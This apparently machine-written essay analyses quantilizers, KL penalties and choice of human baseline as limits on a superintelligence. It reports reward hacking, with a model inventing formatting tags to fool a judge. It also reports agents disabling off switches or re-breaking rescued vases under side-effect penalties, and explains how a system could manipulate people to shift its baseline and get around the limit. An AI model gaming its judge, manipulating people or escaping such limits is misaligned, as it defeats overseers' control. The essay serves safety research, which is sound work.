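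As with a single choice, the worst case puts the entire hidden loss in the situation that the system has made most common relative to people. The rule is therefore to choose the policy with the largest value of

average proxy reward − k × largest ratio of the system's time in a situation to people's time in it.

Suppose operators use loose thresholds 5% of the time, and the proxy gives 3 points for a day with loose thresholds and 1 point for any other day. Using loose thresholds every day would raise the average proxy reward from 1.1 to 3, but would make such days twenty times as common. With k = 0.05, the guarantee is 3 − 20 × 0.05 = 2, compared with 1.05 for copying the operators, so the system switches to loose thresholds every day. With k = 0.15, switching guarantees 0 and copying guarantees 0.95, so the system keeps the human rate.

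The rule also penalizes the compounding in the blackout example. In about one history in a million, people end up with a threshold that has been loosened twenty times. A system that always ended up there would have a ratio of about one million, so the rule would subtract about a million times k, even though each decision only doubled a probability.

Kosoy proves that the system can follow the best policy without remembering how it reached its current situation. If the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the policy also doesn't need to change over time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the number of situations and actions. Adding the limit therefore doesn't make planning fundamentally harder, as long as the builders know how actions lead from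 one situation to another.

#### Whether the assumption suits irreversible events

The guarantee holds only if the hidden loss depends on the current situation and adds up over time. A permanent disaster can meet these conditions if the builders treat its aftermath as a situation the system never leaves and count a loss for every year spent there. But the limit is then relative to people who may eventually cause the same disaster.

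Suppose human policy has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a permanent disaster. The table shows how the result depends on how quickly the weight on future years falls.

| Fall in weight each year | Share of weighted time people spend in the aftermath | Largest ratio if the system causes the disaster at once | Largest ratio if the system always avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 11 | 1.1 |
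| 0.01% | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |

With the longer view, avoiding the disaster counts as a much larger departure from human policy than causing it immediately. If the proxy does not reflect the disaster, quantilal control could favour the policy that causes it. Discounting the future more steeply avoids this problem, but only by giving little importance to later centuries. Kosoy proposed extending the method to environments with traps, assuming that the reference policy has only a small chance of falling into one. That assumption is reasonable for a short task, but much harder to defend for a civilization over thousands of years.

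Harms that depend on past events are also difficult, because the current situation must then include a record of those events. In the blackout example, recording how many times the operators loosened the threshold is enough, which gives 21 possible situations at the end of twenty years. If the order mattered too, there would be about a million. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of situations can still be impractical if that number doubles with every decision. Recording everything would turn the rule into a limit on complete histories, with the loss of benefit described earlier.

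### When each improved world becomes the next baseline

So far the human baseline has stayed the same, but builders may want to update it as people's circumstances change. However, if the new baseline is the world the system has already improved, each modest step starts from the result of the last one.

Suppose a quantilizer selects from the top half of its baseline once a year, always using the same proxy. If the builders renew the baseline after every selection, the second selection comes from the top half of the top half, or the top quarter of the original baseline. The table shows the results after twenty years, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed and that the average hidden loss under the original baseline is at most 0.05.

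| Baseline | Fraction of original worlds selected | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Renewed every five years | 1/16 | 1.97 | 0.80 |
| Renewed every year | About one in a million | 4.96 | About 52,000 |

In this example, renewing the baseline every five years gives a better guarantee than keeping it fixed, 1.17 compared with 0.70. But the builders could get the same result without renewal by lowering q to 1/16.

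A KL penalty compounds in a similar way. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each option's baseline probability by exp(score/β), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Making that policy the new baseline and optimizing again multiplies the probability by the same factor again. After n rounds, the factor is exp(n × score/β), the same as in one round with a penalty of β/n.

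Suppose each round raises the average score by half a standard deviation, with a KL divergence of only 0.125 nats from the previous round. After twenty rounds, the average is ten standard deviations above the original, a level that fewer than one in 10²³ of the original worlds would reach. Adding up the KL divergences of the separate rounds would greatly underestimate the total change, giving 2.5 nats when the divergence from the original baseline is 50 nats.

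### Why renewed references did better in experiments

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a practical difference between renewing the baseline and using a weaker penalty from the start. If renewal only weakened the penalty, the choice should make little difference. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, with a KL penalty towards a reference model. They kept the reference fixed in some runs and replaced it with the current model in others, usually every 200 training steps. A learned reward model served as the proxy, and a separate reward model stood in for true value.

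Five rounds with a penalty of 0.3 should have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, about where Ackermann and colleagues expected the two methods to match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with renewed references. The table shows how often the separate reward model preferred each trained model's summary to a reference summary.

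| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Renewed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The mathematical result describes only the optimum of each round, not how training reaches it. Ackermann and colleagues think renewal leads training towards flatter optima, where small changes to the model don't reduce its reward much. If an answer scores highly only when its wording is exactly right, the score is more likely to come from an error in the proxy. Within each round, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued, the model's optimum became flatter and the proxy became more accurate on the model's current answers. The next round then started from a region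 where the proxy was more reliable.

They also tested whether renewal works simply by relaxing the penalty. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed penalty they tried matched renewal. Gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the original reference helped, but less than renewal did. They suggest that a renewed reference holds the model near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model does not. Longer rounds generally worked better but required more computation.

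This advantage did not appear consistently in a second task, in which models followed general instructions and another language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, judged their answers.

| Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty | Fixed reference | Renewed reference | Flatness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

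The method in the last column, which encourages flat optima directly and has no KL penalty, did best at every size. This suggests that the benefit of renewal comes from flatness and doesn't require a moving baseline. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different reward models, renewal beat the flatness penalty only with the most accurate reward model, which needed the least correction.

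Flatness is also an uncertain guide to true value. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong across a wide, flat region, in which case their method might encourage the error. Reported satisfaction could have this problem, because many different ways of altering people's brains might produce high scores. The paper's theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models produce separate words, and its measure of true reward was a learned model.

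The experiments involved few renewals. In the test of round length, for instance, training lasted 1,500 steps, or seven and a half rounds of 200. The mathematical result still implies that the effective penalty approaches zero if the rounds continue indefinitely, so a better route to the optimum does not permanently limit how far the system can go.

### Choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline

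A fixed baseline limits the total departure from the original human policy, however long the system runs. But human conduct from one period may be a poor guide to another. Records from a coal-powered grid, for example, may not show how operators would manage one powered mainly by wind and batteries. The system would then have to follow outdated practice or rely on an imitator's extrapolation to conditions the records don't cover.

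Periodic renewal can correct this if people learn about the hidden losses between rounds. After one selection with q = 0.5, the average hidden loss may have doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. If people live with the results long enough to find and remove the faults, they may bring the average back to 0.05, and the next selection can start with the original guarantee. If they only record that the proxy score rose, they have no reason to restart the calculation from 0.05. Annual renewal would also miss a loss that takes fifty years to appear. And if the system has changed what people want, their approval is weaker evidence that the new baseline is safe.

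A continuously updated baseline compares the system only with its own very recent behaviour. Like a limit on each training update, it may slow the system enough for people to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit the total change. The closest evidence from Ackermann and colleagues comes from training without a KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a penalty towards the original model. A smaller model trained without a penalty produced extra brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge. When a program checked the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 73% without the penalty and 72% with it, so the penalty mattered mainly when the proxy was easy to fool.

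Builders can also update the baseline as conditions change while keeping a single limit on the system's total departure from human choices. With an overall limit of ten, twenty updates would allow an average ratio of only 1.12 each. For this to work, the updated baseline has to describe what people would do in the new conditions without the system's earlier selections. As the system shapes more of the world, builders have fewer observations of that alternative and must rely more on a model of it.

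## Which human choices should count as the baseline

A limit on how far a system may depart from a baseline protects people only if the baseline is fairly safe. With the wrong baseline, even a very mild optimizer may be likely to take power from people.

### Why the baseline carries the safety

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign a high, a middle and a low score to these three outcomes. Death gets the high score in only two of them, so a maximizer goes right in the other four. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a baseline that treats all three outcomes as equally likely chooses the top outcome two thirds of the time and the middle one a third of the time, so it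 is also more likely to go right in those four cases.

Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it keeps more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the outcomes that require power contain n copies of those that don't, at least n times as many rearrangements of the scores favour the outcomes that require power as favour the others. The result covers maximizers, quantilizers with a uniform baseline, and systems that minimize their scores.

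Suppose a superintelligence could bring about 1,000 outcomes, and 990 of them require it to take control from people first. If an outcome's score is unrelated to whether it requires taking control, a quantilizer with a uniform baseline takes control 99% of the time on average, whatever q is. But if a human baseline gives those 990 outcomes a combined probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes control at most one time in 1,000.

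The theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, whereas builders choose goals for a purpose. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how far such results support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival. Turner and Tadepalli themselves exclude systems that share human interests, and they worry less about systems that people can redirect only from one action to another. The theorem still shows that mild optimization without a trusted baseline does not always prevent power-seeking.

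Builders can also make a safe baseline unsafe by discarding useless results. Suppose one plan in 1,000 under the human baseline is useful, and one in 100,000 is both useful and dangerous. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses a dangerous plan at most once in 10,000 draws. If the builders keep drawing until they get a useful plan, they are in effect using a baseline where 1% of plans are dangerous, and the maximum chance of choosing a dangerous plan rises to 10%.

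### Five baselines and three cases

Builders could use as the baseline how people behave now, how the world would be without the superintelligence, what people would pick from a menu, what they would choose after long reflection, or what happens if the system does nothing. Three cases show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the first, two neighbouring countries will probably go to war over a dispute that a good mediator could settle. In the second, people raise tens of billions of animals a year on factory farms, where many suffer badly. In the third, a country that forbids assisted dying is divided over whether to legalize it.

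**Present human behaviour** is the easiest baseline to estimate, because builders can use records of what people do in each kind of situation. It preserves working routines and unwritten precautions, but also habits such as mobilizing armies and buying factory-farmed meat. Factory farming, which billions of people take part in, undermines Carey's argument that the average hidden loss should be small because people usually avoid harms that their instructions leave out. If animal suffering matters and the proxy ignores it, nearly every human-chosen world has a large hidden loss before the system does anything.

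**The world without the superintelligence** is a forecast of what would happen if nobody had ever turned the system on. Forecasters could estimate it from earlier history, though with less confidence each year. The forecast includes people changing their minds, electing new governments and inventing substitutes for meat. It must also include their neglect. Ord reports in *The Precipice Revisited* that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew while nuclear risk was rising. The builders must also decide whether "without the superintelligence" means without theirs or without any, since a rival might have built one.

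With **a menu**, people choose among descriptions of possible worlds through surveys, votes or citizens' assemblies. Almost everyone in two countries at war might choose peace, but they would be evenly split over which side's terms they wanted. The wording also matters, since many people who would choose a world without factory farms might reject it if the description included the doubled price of meat.

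An early proposal takes as its baseline what people would want after **long reflection**. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This baseline can treat an almost universal habit as a mistake, as most people now regard slavery. But nobody can observe the result of such reflection, so builders would depend entirely on a model of it, and different ways of reflecting might lead to different answers. The baseline may also protect less well against bizarre acts. If people would conclude after a thousand years of thought that they should redesign every wild ecosystem to end predation, the baseline gives that project a high probability, however alarming it seems today.

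**Inaction** means that the system does nothing. On the first day this is almost the same as the world without the system, but the two differ more as people come to rely on the system. After it has run a power grid for ten years, doing nothing causes a blackout, whereas in the world without it, trained operators would still be running the grid.

The table gives an invented probability for each result over the next twenty years, and then the highest probability that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could give that result.

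| Baseline | The countries stay at peace | Factory farming ends | Assisted dying becomes legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present behaviour | 40%, up to 100% | 0.1%, up to 1% | 10%, up to 100% |
| World without the superintelligence | 40%, up to 100% | 4%, up to 40% | 30%, up to 100% |
| Menu | 98%, up to 100% | 35%, up to 100% | 55%, up to 100% |
| Long reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inaction, after ten years of reliance | 5%, up to 50% | 4%, up to 40% | 30%, up to 100% |

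The limit restrains the system most where human practice is nearly unanimous, so the first baseline protects factory farming almost completely. It hardly restrains the system where people are divided. Wherever the table has a number for assisted dying, legalization and the ban each have a probability of at least 10%, so the quantilizer can make either one certain, depending on which the proxy favours. If the proxy somehow favoured war, the quantilizer could also make war certain under every baseline with a number except the menu, which limits the probability of war to 20%.

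Unlike a majority vote, a quantilizer based on a menu can therefore go against what most people want. With q = 0.1, it can always choose a world that only a tenth of people picked, even if everyone else opposes it.

### How the reference point changes what counts as harm

Whether a system has harmed someone also depends on the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action or policy. The default doesn't have to be doing nothing, and the paper offers no general method for choosing it. Suppose a patient would live two years without treatment, six with an older drug and eight with a newer one. A doctor who prescribes the older drug adds four years to the patient's life if the default is no treatment, but takes away two if the default is the newer drug.

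*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) compares the outcome with a default level of wellbeing, partly to distinguish harming people from merely failing to benefit them. According to the paper, reasonable people can still choose different defaults for euthanasia and so disagree about whether anyone was harmed. The dispute over assisted dying is partly about which default to use, so builders can't settle it by telling the system to avoid harm.

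The verdicts in the other cases also depend on the baseline. A system that lets the two countries fight harms nobody relative to inaction, but relative to the peace people would have chosen, every death is one it failed to prevent. Closing factory farms harms farmers relative to present behaviour, while keeping them open harms animals relative to a world in which people had reflected and closed them. Policy-relative harm, which makes human policy the default, would count only the farmers' loss.

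In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from an agent's reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state. One of their distance measures, relative reachability, is the average amount by which the agent has made other states harder to reach. They tested three baselines in small simulated worlds.

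The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the person. An inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing, removes this problem because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase departs from the inaction baseline. With some versions of the penalty for such departures, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

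A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that rescues a vase is penalized once, when it acts, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. In runs averaged over 20 random seeds, agents given a relative reachability penalty with this baseline avoided both undoing rescues and interfering with events they hadn't caused. Krakovna and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the agent's true performance, which builders of a real system couldn't observe.

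A similar penalty could cause problems in the three cases. A system that compared the world with its starting state might block the legalization of assisted dying, just as the agent blocked the meal. A system that had made peace between the countries, and compared the world with one in which it had never acted, would be penalized for every year without the war that would otherwise have happened. It would then have an incentive to let the war start after all.

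Stepwise inaction fails as a baseline when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing it would crash, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A superintelligence that people had come to depend on would always be in this position. For example, if its withdrawal would cause a war, almost any outcome short of war would count as an improvement.

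The way distance from the baseline is measured also matters. With an inaction baseline, some penalties that counted only lost options led the agent to disable its off switch. Penalties that counted both gains and losses prevented this, but they also discourage useful changes. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, takes the second approach and penalizes any change in an agent's ability to do a range of other tasks. In his tests, the agent behaved cautiously even when these tasks were randomly generated. A quantilizer does not measure its effects on the world, so its protection depends more on how probable bad effects are under the baseline.

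### A baseline that already contains catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, counting permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. If one in six human-chosen worlds ends this way, a quantilizer's guarantee caps its probability of choosing such a world at 1/(6q). For any q below 1/6, that cap is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the risk.

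These estimates are very uncertain. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times higher or lower, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this may understate the uncertainty. Ord later judged that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, partly because scientists had ruled out some of the worst climate cases. In 2022, Turner gave a probability of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the possibility that leading estimates are 50,000 times too high. The table applies the quantilizer's formula to these figures.

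| Assumed risk under the baseline | Probability | Limit with q = 0.5 | Limit with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's total | 1 in 6 | 33% | None |
| A third of Ord's total | 1 in 18 | 11% | 56% |
| Turner's figure for AI | 70% | None | None |
| Ord's total divided by 50,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The risk of catastrophe in the baseline depends on which world is chosen. Ord attributes about one chance in ten to unaligned AI, though it's unclear which kinds of AI catastrophe he meant to include. If the builders choose a world without any superintelligence and subtract that risk, roughly 7% remains. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still raise it to about 70%.

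The worst case assumes that catastrophes score well on the proxy. Extinction usually wouldn't, since any sensible measure of a century would give a low score if everyone died. Permanent dystopias are more likely to score well, because a government that controls what people say can also make them report satisfaction. Suppose a tenth of Ord's one-in-six total consists of catastrophes that score highly, and the rest score poorly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never choose the low-scoring ones, but it could raise the probability of the high-scoring ones from one in 60 to one in six, leaving the total risk unchanged but made up entirely of catastrophes that the proxy doesn't detect.

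Conservative policy improvement has a similar weakness. If human policy carries a one-in-six risk of catastrophe, a system that is only required to do no worse than human policy can run the same risk. To require a smaller risk, the builders need a safer baseline or a separate rule against catastrophe.

### Human habits with more than human power

People formed their habits when each of them had little power. A minister who drafts a careless rule has to get it past colleagues, courts and the officials who carry it out, so most careless drafts do little damage. Careless drafting would therefore appear in the records as a common habit with a small hidden loss. If a superintelligence drafted rules in the same way and put them into effect overnight, nobody would catch the mistakes, yet the drafting would still count as normal under a baseline over actions.

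Different people's mistakes also tend to cancel out. Suppose a million people each make a decision with an error of typical size 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their total has a typical size of about 1,000. If a single system makes all million decisions with the same error of size 1, the total is 1,000,000, a thousand times larger, even though each decision resembles a human one.

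A few rulers have had something closer to this kind of power. When Stalin forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms, the famine that followed killed millions, and nobody in the country could stop him. Builders who want to know how people behave with great power would have to learn from such rulers, who were hardly typical, or use an imitator to predict, far outside its data, how an ordinary person would act in a position that no ordinary person has held.

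A baseline over whole worlds avoids part of this problem, since each world already includes the results of whatever power people had in it. But the system still has to bring about the world it draws. If it draws a century in which mass protests force the two governments to make peace, it might have to manipulate millions of people into protesting. The newspapers would report the same events, but the world would contain manipulation on a scale that people could never have managed.

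The builders could describe worlds in enough detail to include the system's methods. But if the baseline is the world without the superintelligence, every world the system shapes would then have probability zero, and the system couldn't choose any of them. If the descriptions leave out the system's methods, the limit doesn't restrain those methods. The builders would need a second baseline, over the system's own actions, to keep its methods within human bounds.

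### Whose choices count

A forecast of human behaviour weights people by their influence. Two heads of government largely determine whether their countries go to war, while the millions who would die in it hardly affect the forecast. A menu can give everyone an equal vote, but somebody still has to decide whether to include children, foreigners and people with no access to the survey. Future people and animals can't answer, so their interests enter a human baseline only as far as present people care about them.

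The builders must also decide how to combine individual choices. Suppose 1% of people would start a war if they controlled a superintelligence. If the baseline draws one person at random, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has up to a 10% chance of starting a war. If the baseline draws nine people and follows the majority, the chance that at least five want war is about one in 80 million, and the quantilizer can raise that to at most about one in eight million. This calculation assumes that the nine people decide independently, but people who share newspapers and leaders often don't.

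A committee suppresses unusual good ideas in the same way. If 10% of people would support ending factory farming, a randomly chosen committee of nine would have a majority for it less than once in 1,000 draws. Using committees to make the baseline safer against rare malice therefore also makes it less likely to include reforms that begin with a minority.

If the groups negotiate over what the system should do, the baseline is their disagreement point, which is what each group gets if they fail to agree. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the groups choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 units of benefit. If both would get nothing without a deal, each receives 50. If one would have 60 without a deal and the other 20, they share the remaining 20 equally and end up with 70 and 30, so the first group keeps its 40-unit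 advantage.

For the two countries, this means the one more likely to win a war gets better peace terms. If governments know when the builders will measure the baseline, each also has a reason to arm beforehand. Animals gain nothing from such a bargain unless a human party speaks for them, and farmers can demand compensation for any change.

Assisted dying is a harder case because the groups disagree about what counts as a gain. Under a rule that requires everyone to benefit, the present law stays in place. If the country had legalized assisted dying a year before the builders fixed the baseline, it would stay legal. Anyone who wants a neutral baseline would have to explain why the result should depend on that date. They could use the menu instead, but then a narrow majority might override a minority on a question of conscience.

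### When AI systems shape the choices

The quantilizer's limit depends on the baseline staying independent of the system. If the system can influence people before anyone measures their choices, it can get around the limit. Suppose 1% of people would pick a certain world from a menu. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose that world at most 10% of the time. If the system first persuades another 9% of people to pick it, the system can choose that world every time without exceeding the limit.

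Nobody has to intend this. Turner describes a possible future in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention, as advertising systems already do on social media, and people gradually lose control. Small shifts can change a close vote. If 45% of people favour assisted dying and 40% of the population consults an assistant that raises its users' support to 70%, total support rises to 55%. The new majority would appear in the baseline as a human choice.

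Present behaviour, menus and inaction are open to this influence once the system is running. A forecast of the world without the superintelligence excludes that system's influence but not the influence of earlier AI systems. Long reflection may be the most exposed. People can't think for a thousand years, so an AI system would have to simulate the process, and a slight bias at each step could lead to conclusions that no one would have reached without the bias.

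Measuring people's choices before deployment would avoid this influence, but it would leave out anything useful that people learned from the system. If people change their minds after an assistant tells them how animals live on factory farms, the baseline has probably improved. The builders would have to judge which kinds of influence to allow, and their judgment would affect the result.

### A predicted choice and an actual one

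A system that only does things people could have chosen themselves doesn't necessarily respect self-determination, because predicting people's choices is different from letting them choose. If forecasters were 99% sure who would win an election, few people would agree to cancel the vote and install the predicted winner. The case for saying that a quantilizer represents people is even weaker, because it favours actions that score well on its proxy over those people would most likely choose.

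Predicting what people would want is appropriate when they can't choose for themselves. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient often ask what the patient would have wanted. A system with ten minutes to prevent a missile launch might reasonably act because nearly everyone in both countries would want the launch stopped. This reasoning doesn't extend to assisted dying, because the system could wait for people to vote.

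Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* (2009) shows how a system can take a choice away from someone while barely acting. A powerful AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 by his own efforts. It wants him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250. On one view he has earned 99.975% of the money, but on another his work made no difference, because the AI would have given him the full million if he had done nothing.

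Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives the man $1,000,000 whatever he does. The man earns the rest himself and ends up with $1,999,750. This AI helps him far more but constrains him less, since every dollar he earns adds to what he has. The size of a system's intervention is therefore a poor measure of how much control it takes from people.

The same argument applies to a superintelligence that draws a human-chosen world and brings it about. If people in that world would vote to legalize assisted dying, a system committed to producing it must correct any event that would lead them to vote otherwise. People still cast real ballots, but the result no longer depends on what they think. The century could match in every detail one that people would have created and still not be their own work.

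Yudkowsky also worries that people who trusted a superintelligence to rescue them might make little effort, like some children of very rich parents who don't need to. The system could hide how much it would help, but he thinks people may reasonably want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

As a remedy, he suggests a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use. He compares this to legal precedent. Courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the law and make plans, even if a judge could reach a better result in a particular case. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such rules, fades into the background and disappears when nobody needs it, though he wouldn't program this personal preference into it directly.

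A commenter on *Free to Optimize* objected that good rules might be too complicated to work without an intelligence to apply them, which would leave people under the control of an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that rules can be mathematically complex and still easy to predict, as judges' decisions are for people who reason like them. A further difficulty is that if a system can foresee the results of every set of rules and picks the rules to get one particular result, it has decided the matter just as surely as if it had intervened directly.

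A quantilizer could leave more decisions to people if it proposed rules instead of choosing how the whole century goes. For the war, it might draft a treaty with reliable inspections and let the two countries accept or refuse it. For assisted dying, it could set out the evidence and not interfere in the vote. People would then actually make the choice, so they could reject a bad proposal that had scored well on the proxy, but they could also refuse a good treaty and go to war.

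Factory farming fits this approach least well. A superintelligence could develop cheap substitutes for meat and let people decide whether to buy them, which would respect the buyers' freedom completely. But the animals would go on suffering for as long as people took to decide. Human self-determination alone can't justify that delay, because the animals it harms have no part in the choice.
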